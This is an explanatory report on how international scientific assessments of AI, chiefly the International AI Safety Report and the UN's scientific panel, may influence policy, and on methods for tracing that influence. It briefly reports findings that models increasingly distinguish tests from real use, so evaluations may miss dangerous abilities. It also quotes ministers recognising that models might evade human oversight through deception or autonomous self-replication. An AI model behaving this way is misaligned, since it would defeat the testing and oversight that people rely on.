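# How International Scientific Assessments of AI Influence Policy

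## What are the international AI assessments, and whom are they meant to inform?

In an international scientific assessment of AI, experts from many countries summarize for governments what research shows about the technology's abilities and risks. Two bodies produce the best-known assessments. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, writes the *International AI Safety Report* (the Report), which grew out of a 2023 summit and has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which Bengio also co-chairs, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

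Governments have a practical reason to want this work. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that few governments, even among the richer ones, have enough specialists of their own to judge what the most powerful AI models can do. The research is also too large and scattered for most ministries to read for themselves. The second edition of the Report cites 1,451 references in 220 pages, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI.

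### What makes something an assessment

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, calls for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research". A laboratory does research when it measures how often a model disobeys its instructions, while people who write an assessment collect that measurement along with many others, judge how good each one is, and state what the measurements jointly support. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024), the Report's founding rules, published by the British government, requires the writers to make clear where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. It also lets them cite high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait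 for peer review.

Advocacy is separate from assessment, though the same people sometimes do both. On 23 September 2026, Bengio, speaking for himself, told the members of the UN Security Council that they faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI agents and urged them to act (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). When the UN panel released its preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait". UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported his remark in the same article as the panel's findings, so a quick reader could easily mistake a politician's conclusion for the scientists'.

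Unlike both, regulation binds people. The United Nations says in its *FAQ* that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain then commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page. Older documents call it "State of the Science", the name used at Bletchley, or *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the title of the interim edition of May 2024. The report focuses throughout on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models.

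More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 100 experts contributed in some way. In the review process the report describes, outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts they know about. A consolidated draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations, companies and the Expert Advisory Panel. In 2026 the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers take up comments where they think it appropriate.

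Governments comment on drafts of the Report through the Expert Advisory Panel. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), each nominate a representative. The members have no veto. Under the founding rules, the Chair seeks consensus among them and decides alone if that fails. A member who still disagrees can have the dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix. This arrangement is much looser than that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. No government has to agree with the Report before it comes out, so none has formally endorsed its wording.

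Panel members are also to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, last updated in July 2025. Some members are professors, and others are officials close to policy, such as France's national coordinator for AI and an adviser in the European AI Office. The list also included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues name in the 2026 edition.

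Britain has kept a large practical role. It owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat, now together with Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The UK government has promised to keep providing a secretariat until the countries agree on a permanent international home. It also maintains that neither industry nor any government influenced the content. The rules support this claim by giving the Chair the final say on every sentence, but the claim comes from the government that commissioned the work.

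The two full editions differ in scope. The January 2025 edition covered a wide range of subjects, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For the February 2026 edition, the team dropped those subjects and kept to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. Two shorter Key Updates appeared between these editions. In his foreword to the *First Key Update* (2025), Bengio explained that significant changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks, too quickly for a yearly publication to keep up. That update, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second Key Update* (2025), published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

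### The UN panel

The UN panel has more formal origins. UN member states agreed to set it up in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025. An open call that autumn drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it held a recorded vote on the appointments at the request of the United States, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

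Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. On 3 March 2026 they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work or approve its findings. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

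It answers to governments in two places. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the panel presents an annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that the same resolution created. The preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
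- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel published the report only about four months after its first meeting, and "preliminary" is a fair description. The United Nations (2026) announced it as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's members affirm "broad" agreement with the text but don't have to endorse every point.

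### What they tell policymakers

Some of the findings measure what AI can do. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Such figures soon go out of date. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Other findings concern harms, and the evidence for these varies in strength. AI companies have published analyses of real cyberattacks in which criminals and state-linked groups used their tools. On the likelihood of humans losing control of AI systems, however, experts' views vary widely, according to a summary of the 2026 edition on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The assessments also examine safeguards. Twelve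 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. The UN panel pays more attention to who has AI and who lacks it, and includes an estimate that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Both groups also list questions that remain unanswered.

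### The rule against recommending policy

Neither group may give policy advice. Under the Report's founding rules, "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations." The General Assembly describes the UN panel's output as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", close to the formula that the IPCC has long used. This restriction is politically attractive because governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI at all can still nominate experts to the same body and receive the same document.

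In practice, it is hard to keep assessing evidence separate from recommending policy. The UN panel's executive summary comes close to a recommendation when it says that realising AI's benefits safely "requires dedicated investments and policies". Summaries by readers can go further than the text they describe. Bengio and colleagues discuss the value of layering several safeguards so that no single failure leads to serious harm. Inside Privacy accurately reported that the Report "points to" this approach, but IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a sustainable-development institute's summary of the same edition, said "the report recommends" it. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page repeats the rule that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations, but then adds one of its own, concluding that the uncertainty over AI's progress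 to 2030 shows a further need for policymakers and others to adopt "appropriate risk management practices".

If an assessment of this kind influences policy at all, it would have to do so in roughly this way, which leaves very little trace. The influence of a body that gives advice is easier to trace. The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in its 2024 final report, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. Other things surely contributed, but anyone can see that the result matches the proposal. The Report offers no list of proposals to compare with later policy.

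An assessment's influence is also hard to trace because it contains no new research. An official who decides that developers must test their models before release may have got the idea from the Report, from one of the papers it cites, or from a company that was already testing its models. The findings also fit more than one policy. The Report stresses that acting too early and waiting too long both carry risks, which it calls the "evidence dilemma", so a government that regulates and one that holds off can both claim that their policies are consistent with it.

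### The audiences

The Report went first to the **AI summits**, a series of intergovernmental meetings that companies and researchers also attend. Its mandate came from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The team presented an interim edition at Seoul in May 2024 and the first full edition at Paris in February 2025, and it timed the second full edition for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. At the end of a summit, willing governments endorse an outcome document, which is a declaration or statement without legal force. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

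The **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a separate process that has also met in Geneva. It brings together all UN member states, along with companies, academics and civil society, for up to two days a year, and it has no power to regulate. Its co-chairs write a summary of each session. Before the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027, the co-chairs of the second session will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

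The **EU AI Act**, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI and has far more legal force than either forum. It puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. (Bengio and colleagues use the term for broad effects on society, such as those on jobs and human autonomy.) Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary **Code of Practice** of July 2025.

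**National legislatures** make the law in most other places. The second edition of the Report found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

**Safety institutes** are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Staff at these institutes know the research firsthand, so they probably learn less from an assessment than ministry officials do. The British institute also houses the Report's secretariat, so ideas could pass as easily from the institute to the Report as in the other direction.

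### Timeline

| Date | Assessments | Policy events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain announces the future Report | Bletchley Park summit |
| February 2024 | Britain publishes the Report's founding rules | |
| May 2024 | Interim edition of the Report | Seoul summit |
| August 2024 | | EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| January–February 2025 | First full edition of the Report (29 January) | Paris summit (February) |
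| July 2025 | | EU Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin to apply (2 August); General Assembly creates the UN panel and the Global Dialogue (26 August) |
| October–November 2025 | First Key Update (15 October); Second Key Update (25 November) | |
| February 2026 | Second full edition of the Report (3 February) | General Assembly appoints the UN panel (12 February); New Delhi summit (from 16 February) |
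| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report (1 July) | First Global Dialogue, Geneva (6–7 July) |
| 2027 (planned) | UN panel's first comprehensive report | Second Global Dialogue, New York (May); Geneva summit (21–22 June); review of the Global Digital Compact |

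## How can a policy change be traced to an assessment?

An assessment influences a policy if the policy would have been different without it. The assessment may change what a law requires, when it takes effect or whether a government acts at all. An assessment that persuaded a ministry to shelve a bill would count, even though no new law would result.

No one can observe what would have happened in 2025 without the Report, so an investigator has to infer it from what did happen. Most of the experience with such inferences comes from health policy, development aid and political science. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviews 144 studies of how research affects health policy and lists the lack of a comparison among the field's basic difficulties. Jess Dart's *Assessing research contribution claims* recommends at the very least a "what else test", in which the investigator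 looks for other things that could have produced the same change.

This definition is stricter than the ordinary use of "influence". *Making causal claims* (2012), by the evaluator John Mayne, proposed a looser idea called the contributory cause. A contributory cause is a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to bring about the result, though a different package might also have been enough. Suppose legislators read the Report and then require developers to test their models, but a safety institute had already drafted the same requirement and would have got it passed in the same month. The Report contributed in Mayne's sense, because it was part of how the law came about, but it made no difference to the law. An official who says that the Report "informed" a decision may be claiming only that it contributed.

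### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Carol Weiss (1979) described seven ways policymakers use research. Later scholars mostly work with three broader types. The 2026 edition's finding that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use can illustrate all three. The governments in these examples are imaginary.

*Instrumental use* means applying research to a particular decision. For example, a ministry might plan to test AI models once, before release. After reading a finding in an assessment, its staff might change the plan so that inspectors also check models after release.

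*Conceptual use* means that research changes how people understand a problem. Legislators read the same finding and stop treating a passed test as proof of safety. They don't change any laws that year, but they ask company witnesses different questions.

*Symbolic use* means citing research to justify a position already held. For example, a government might decide to enlarge its safety institute, and a press officer might then quote a sentence from an assessment to support the decision.

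The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) adds imposed use, where a rule obliges officials to apply research. No such rule covers either AI assessment. The UN panel must present its report to governments every year, but they don't have to use it.

The assessments are mostly meant for conceptual use. Bengio and colleagues describe their fundamental goal as "a shared understanding" of AI's capabilities, its risks and the techniques for reducing them. Weiss thought conceptual use was perhaps the most common way for research to matter, with ideas filtering into officials' minds over years, while direct influence on a decision took "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". She did not think this gradual influence was always good, because ideas can become oversimplified or wrong along the way, which she called "endarkenment".

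Conceptual use is also the hardest to trace. The National Research Council points out that investigators can't observe what officials are thinking, and that officials themselves probably can't sharply distinguish the ways they use research. Landry et al. report the complaint that "conceptual" and "symbolic" become catch-all categories. The types are still useful for deciding where to look. Instrumental use should show up as a changed clause or plan. For conceptual use, an investigator would compare the questions people ask and the words they choose over several years. A citation that appears only after the decision suggests symbolic use, though even that may have some value, because opponents find evidence harder to ignore once a government has argued from it.

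### Counting citations

The easiest method is to count how often policy documents cite an assessment. Many researchers use Overton, a database launched in 2019 that collects documents written by or for policymakers. Its software picks out text that looks like a reference and searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, for a match. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025 and found that only 7.7% cited scholarly work. The share was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7% for governments. Documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite research.

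These figures make citation counts hard to interpret. Overton includes think tanks' papers among its policy documents, so an assessment could collect hundreds of citations without any government having cited it. A missing citation is even less informative. If more than 95% of government documents cite no research, the lack of a citation in an AI strategy is almost no evidence of what its writers had read. Murat and colleagues allow that officials may neglect research, or may consult it and leave it out of the final text.

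The database's coverage is also uneven. The United States supplies 40.0% of the documents, and 67.1% are in English. The software works best on references in Western styles, and it tends to miss local literature that lacks a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give their articles. In answers published by SMU Libraries in Singapore, Overton acknowledged gaps for China and some less developed countries. These gaps seriously limit studies of assessments addressed to the whole world.

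A search should cover mentions in the text as well as formal citations. When United Nations University tracked its own research in Overton, its staff ran one search for papers in reference lists and another for the names of its institutes anywhere in the text. The two kinds of search can give very different results. SMU Libraries gives the example of Professor David Chan, whom speakers in Singapore's parliament have mentioned without citing any particular article. A search for the Report would have to include its older names, such as "State of the Science". It would also have to cover both the British government's edition and the preprint, because Overton counts references to policy documents separately from references to scholarship.

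Databases of policies can mislead too. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adopted International Artificial Intelligence safety report* (2025), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, classifies the Report's first full edition as a "design requirement" that Britain adopted on 29 January 2025, although the Report imposes no requirements. A researcher who used the tracker to count new AI rules from that day onward could count the assessment as one of its own effects.

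A citation shows that a document's writers knew of the assessment and wanted readers to know they did. An investigator needs another method to show anything more.

### Comparing drafts

Laws and codes usually go through several drafts. An investigator can find the earliest dated draft that contains a phrase or requirement, then look for it in the assessment and in anything else the drafters could have read.

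A match between a policy document and an assessment is stronger evidence of influence when the matching item is rare. A match on "risk management" proves nothing, because the phrase is so common. A match on "evidence dilemma" is much stronger evidence, because that is the Report's own name for the problem of timing. A shared mistake would be stronger still, since two writers seldom make the same odd error independently.

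Identical words can also have different meanings. The EU AI Act and the Report, for example, use "systemic risk" in different senses, so a word search would find a match where there may be no connection.

Drafts show when and how a text changed, which a citation cannot, but they rarely show why. Newson and colleagues warn that policy documents record the position at a single moment, so a study that relies on them may miss research that entered the discussion earlier and give too much weight to the research they happen to cite.

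### Interviews

Somebody usually knows why a clause was added to a policy, so evaluators can ask, but whom they ask matters a great deal. Newson and colleagues found two groups of studies. In the first group, of 68 studies, evaluators wanted to show the impact of particular research, and they usually started from the research and worked forward. In 26 of these studies, they questioned only researchers. In the second group, of 67 studies, evaluators wanted to know how policymakers use research, and they usually started from a policy and worked backward. Only one of these studies relied on researchers alone, and 28 drew on a broad range of people involved in the policy.

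Working forward from the research tends to exaggerate its role, because the evaluator is looking for it and asks people who are attached to it. Working backward from the policy change also picks up lobbying, budgets and elections, but the evaluator can miss the contribution of any one report among them. Newson and colleagues suggest combining the two. For AI, this would mean following a finding from the Report to the officials who received it, separately following a legal requirement back to the people who proposed it, and seeing whether the trails meet.

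Interviews can reveal contacts that no document records. Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), in *Global environmental assessments*, studied the fifth *Global Environment Outlook* and part of the IPCC's fifth assessment. They describe how work on an assessment creates or alters personal contacts, which can affect how ideas spread. Their evidence is participants' perceptions, so it is good for finding possible routes of influence but weaker for showing that any of them led to a policy change. The same caution applies to AI experts who hold posts in both an assessment and the policy process.

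Timing is also a problem. Most evaluators in the review started after the fact, in some cases 20 years after the research came out, when people remember events as neater than they were. Interviewing officials during the drafting avoids this, but they may be less frank while the political fight continues.

### Contribution analysis

Mayne developed contribution analysis to evaluate Canadian public programmes. In Mayne (2008), *Contribution analysis*, he recommends it for cases where an experiment isn't practical, which certainly includes international AI policy. The evaluation consultancy Itad (2018) describes six steps:

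1. State the causal question and think about what else could explain the result.
2. Write down a theory of change, the chain of events by which the programme should have had its effect, with the assumptions behind each link.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" and look for its weak points.
5. Collect more evidence where the story is weak.
6. Revise the story.

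BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* treats the steps as a loop, since new evidence often forces the investigator to change the theory.

A theory of change for the Report might start with a member of the Expert Advisory Panel reading a draft and briefing the ministry in their home country. The ministry would then put a finding into a consultation paper, and legislators would write a requirement based on it. Each step depends on an assumption, for instance that the ministry listens to its panel member. Some members are professors who may have no regular access to a minister, so that assumption needs to be checked for each country.

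An investigator can conclude that the Report contributed to a policy change only if four conditions hold: the theory of how it contributed is plausible, the assessment went ahead as planned, the expected chain of events occurred, and the investigator has weighed the other influences. The Report easily meets the second condition, and most of the investigator's work goes into the last two.

The method's main weakness is that it offers little guidance on how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Itad cites critics who complain that evaluators often assume the causal links and never test them. A motivated author can construct a plausible contribution story for almost anything. Evaluators also have little earlier work to draw on. Riley, Kernoghan and colleagues (2018), in *Using contribution analysis to evaluate the impacts of research on policy*, call methods for evaluating research's effect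 on policy "especially underdeveloped". Alcamo (2017), in *Evaluating the Impacts of Global Environmental Assessments*, found no widely accepted procedure for comparing the performance of environmental assessments, even though they are much older than those on AI.

### Comparing cases

Another approach is to compare places that an assessment reached with places that it didn't. For example, one could check whether countries with a member on the Expert Advisory Panel adopted testing rules sooner than countries without one. But governments that care about AI risk are probably more likely both to nominate an expert and to pass rules, so a difference in timing could reflect their existing concern rather than the assessment's influence.

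Comparing subjects may work better than comparing countries. The 2026 edition of the Report dropped privacy, copyright and bias, which the 2025 edition had covered. If the Report influences which subjects governments focus on, official documents should have drawn on it less for those three subjects after February 2026, while continuing to draw on it for cyberattacks and loss of control. This test is imperfect because the UN panel took up some of the dropped subjects within months.

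Comparing cases can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, and it can count against a theory. If countries without a panel member adopted the same rules at the same time as a country with one, the member's briefings look less important. But comparison can't show what happened inside any one ministry. The political scientist David Collier argues in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) that designs based on matching a few cases badly need support from evidence within each case.

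### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing provides that kind of evidence. An investigator takes a single case, lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looks for it. Collier suggests starting with a good narrative or a timeline. He then sorts the evidence into four tests, according to whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting an explanation. The examples in the table are invented and concern the claim that the Report led legislators to put a testing requirement into a bill.

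| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The bill's sponsor attended a briefing on the Report |
| Hoop | Still in the running | Eliminated | The drafters could have seen the Report, or a draft of it, before they wrote the requirement |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker, but not eliminated | An internal memo gives a finding from the Report as the reason for the requirement |
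| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A complete drafting record shows whether the drafters acted on the Report alone, after rejecting the same idea from everyone else |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies from a blow to the head. Someone had drugged the stable boy's curry, and only a person in the trainer's household could have done it, so a suspicious stranger fails a hoop test and is eliminated. The trainer was carrying an unusual surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun that proves he meant to harm the horse if the investigator assumes there is no innocent reason for a man to carry one at night, but only a straw in the wind if the investigator assumes there might be.

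Holmes concludes that the horse killed its trainer. No single clue establishes this, but he has ruled out the other suspects and several weaker clues fit. In social science, a single piece of evidence is rarely "doubly decisive", meaning that it both confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Investigators usually have to combine several tests to achieve the same result. Holmes, however, had a short list of suspects. Companies, think tanks, civil servants, newspapers and other governments may all have influenced an AI bill, and ruling out three of ten possible influences does little to show that an assessment contributed.

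Rival explanations can also be compatible, a point Collier adopted from Sherry Zaks in a 2019 addendum. A cyberattack might have convinced legislators to act, while the Report gave them an idea of what to require. In that case, proving that the cyberattack mattered would not refute the claim about the Report.

Process tracing can be used to study ideas as well as decisions. One of Collier's examples is a 1999 study by Tannenwald, who argued that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in the Second World War created a taboo that restrained later American policy. Before she could treat the taboo as a cause, she had to establish that people reacted with horror, how widespread the reaction was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Anyone who claims that the assessments changed how governments think about AI must likewise describe that change, starting with what officials thought before.

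### A worked example with probabilities

The four tests sort evidence into categories, but evidence varies in strength by degree. Many methodologists therefore use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. These probabilities are degrees of belief. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains that they express how confident it is rational to be on limited information.

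In this invented example, an investigator wants to know whether an assessment shaped a bill. Before looking at the text, she puts the probability at 0.3. She then finds a distinctive term from the assessment in the bill. If the assessment shaped the bill, she thinks, the term would appear with probability 0.6, since drafters often reword what they borrow. If it didn't, the drafters might still have picked up the term elsewhere, with probability 0.15. The calculation has three steps:

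- The assessment shaped the bill and the term appears: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- The assessment did not shape the bill and the term appears: 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105
- The new probability that it shaped the bill: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.105) = 0.18 / 0.285, or about 0.63

The term has roughly doubled the investigator's confidence. But suppose the rival explanation is that one expert wrote both texts, and that she would have used her favourite term in the bill with probability 0.6 even if the assessment had never existed. The 0.105 becomes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the new probability is 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.3, which is where the investigator began. However striking the shared term is, it is worthless as evidence here because both explanations predict it equally well. The EU's Code of Practice is a hard case for the same reason, since experts worked on both the Code and the assessment.

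The investigator could still look for a smoking gun, which is evidence that strongly supports a claim if found but only slightly weakens it if missing. An example is an internal memo that gives the assessment as the reason for a clause in the bill. She puts the chance of finding one at 0.2 if the assessment shaped the bill, because ministries release few memos, and at 0.01 if it didn't. Finding the memo would raise her estimate of the probability that the assessment shaped the bill from 0.3 to about 0.90, while not finding it would lower her estimate only to about 0.26.

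All these numbers are guesses. Somebody who thinks the distinctive term was already common among specialists might replace 0.15 with 0.4, which lowers the first result from 0.63 to 0.39. But an investigator who writes "the bill clearly echoes the assessment" has made the same guess without stating it, and critics can argue about the 0.15 only if it is written down. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, passes on a remark by Macartan Humphreys that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgments that people had to make anyway.

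The arithmetic is also a reason not to pile up weak evidence. In an example from Itad, an evaluator starts with 0.5 confidence in a claim and finds evidence that would be there with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. Confidence rises only to 0.61. Ten news stories based on one press release deserve less weight than ten separate weak clues, because they all repeat the same clue.

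### Common errors

A bill can resemble an assessment because the same event, such as the release of a powerful new model or a serious cyberattack, prompted both. The risk of mistaking this resemblance for influence is especially large with an assessment, because the bill's drafters may have read the same papers as the assessment's writers. The best evidence of influence is therefore a bill's use of what those writers added themselves, such as their groupings, emphasis and judgments of how strong the evidence is. If the bill follows an original paper on points where the assessment differs, the drafters probably used the paper.

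The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so the Report's first full edition, published in January 2025, can't be the source of anything in it. But governments' representatives see drafts of the Report, so a bill written the month before publication could still draw on it. The relevant date is therefore when a draft first reached someone who could pass it on.

Officials can easily add a reference to a finished policy, so a citation alone doesn't show that the assessment influenced it. An investigator should find out whether the policy changed after its writers encountered the assessment. If an earlier draft contains the same measure without the reference, the assessment probably didn't shape that measure.

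An assessment can influence policy without being cited. A minister may take an idea from an adviser, who heard it from a colleague, who read the Report. By then the idea is common knowledge in the office. Newson and colleagues found that even studies that traced policies backward often stopped at "expert opinion" and did not examine what research had shaped those opinions. Tracing the chain one person further back is tedious, but a citation search cannot replace it.

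**Self-reported impact.** *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release AAP carried when the second edition came out, said the edition's findings "will inform discussions" at the Indian summit. The summit had not yet begun, so this was a hope and should not later be cited as a result. Recipients can also be biased. Itad notes that civil servants may exaggerate a report's effect if they want money from its funders. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel also have a reason to remember success, since their role includes promoting the findings in their own countries. Testimony from one official with no stake in the matter may be better evidence than testimony from a dozen enthusiastic participants.

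**Ignoring cases where nothing happened can exaggerate an assessment's influence.** In the studies that Newson and colleagues reviewed, evaluators often chose cases because an impact seemed likely. Three laws that resemble the Report are weaker evidence of influence if the investigator read fifty laws to find them. A sound search starts with a list of decisions that the assessment could have affected, chosen before anyone knows whether it did, and reports those where no effect was found. The assessment's findings should be listed and reported in the same way, since a few may be widely used while most have no effect.

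### A scale of evidence

The following scale ranks the strength of the evidence, from a mention of the assessment to a demonstrated change in policy. It does not rank the policy's importance, so a minor amendment could reach level 5 while a major law stays at level 1.

| Level | What the investigator has found | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mention | An official or a policy document names or summarises the assessment | The mention may be a courtesy |
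| 2. Specific citation | A policy document uses a particular finding to support a particular measure | The decision may have come first |
| 3. Distinctive match | A rare term or idea from the assessment enters a policy after its drafters could have seen it | Both texts may share an author or a source |
| 4. Documented contribution | Internal records, or people without a stake, show that decision-makers relied on the assessment | They might have decided the same thing anyway |
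| 5. Demonstrated change | There is also good evidence that the policy would have been different without the assessment | The investigator may have overlooked a rival explanation |

The Australian government's page on the 2026 edition is a clear example of level 1. It summarises the findings and names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, as Australia's member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The findings could have reached Australian policy through Zhu, but the page gives no sign that any policy changed.

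A case can skip levels. For example, a memo could place an influence at level 4 even if the policy never cites the assessment. Conceptual use will seldom get beyond level 3, because a gradual change in how officials think has no drafting record. A low level in these cases may reflect the available evidence more than the assessment's influence. When a search finds nothing, the result is "no evidence found". Concluding "no influence" requires a failed hoop test, such as proof that the drafters had finished before any version of the assessment could have reached them.

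## What did summit declarations and the UN dialogue take from the assessments?

Governments have had four obvious chances to put in writing what they take from the assessments, at the AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi and at the first UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. In Seoul, in May 2024, they named the Report, said they would use such work and promised to help produce more. They left the Report out of the Paris statement in 2025 and the New Delhi declaration in 2026. In Geneva, in July 2026, the UN panel presented its findings to most of the world's governments, but the meeting produced no text in which governments could have adopted any of them.

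| Text | Names an assessment? | Endorses a finding? | Commits to future editions? | Attaches an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The Report, as an example | No | No | Use such assessments to guide and align policies, "where appropriate" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | The Report's interim edition | No | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | The planned UN panel, but not the Report | No | Only to setting up the UN panel | No |
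| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Geneva co-chairs' four areas of convergence, September 2026 | No | No, though one point resembles a finding | No | No |

### Seoul, May 2024

Ten countries and the EU made the strongest promise, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They intended to promote a common scientific understanding through assessments such as the Report, "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

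Governments did not say in any of the later texts what they would do with the Report, and the sentence left the leaders wide discretion. "Where appropriate" lets each government decide when the Report is relevant, and "in line with our governance frameworks" means that none has to change its general approach to regulation. "Such as" makes the Report one example among others. Because the promise concerns the future, it shows only that the leaders wanted to be seen consulting shared evidence. Finding out whether they did so would require checking each government's records.

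The leaders most likely used the name in that sentence, "International AI Safety Report", from the start, although the interim edition that had just come out was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and ministers used that title the next day. The shorter name is the title of the full edition of January 2025, so somebody might have updated the British government's web page afterwards. But the shorter name also appears in the Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), to which the Statement of Intent is an annex. That copy probably wasn't taken from the British page, because it has American spellings such as "endeavoring" where the British page has British ones.

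The leaders did not mention the Report in the declaration itself, but they looked forward to the final report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, the group that later proposed the UN panel.

The EU and ministers from 27 countries, including India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, issued a second text on 22 May, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, they "note the publication" of the interim edition. "Note" is one of the weakest verbs in diplomatic language, and one paragraph earlier they "commend" the two host governments. They were warmer about the Report's future, resolving "to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk" and looking forward to the full edition before the summit in France.

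Support from 27 governments for another edition of the Report had some practical value. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed in August that the Report's short initial mandate was nearing its end. Another edition depended on government support. The clearest influence in the Seoul texts is therefore the summit's influence on the assessment.

The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave the Report a slightly larger role than the ministers' text had. It announced that the Report would "continue to underpin" the countries' shared approach to safety science, although the ministers had not written that anything rested on it. A Chinese delegation took part in the discussions in Seoul, but China signed neither text.

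### Did the "severe risks" come from the interim edition?

In paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of their statement, the ministers recognised that the most advanced models could pose "severe risks" in two ways. A model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation" (copying itself and acquiring resources without permission). Both subjects are within the Report's scope. If the ministers took them from the interim edition, Seoul would be the only summit at which governments adopted some of the Report's substance.

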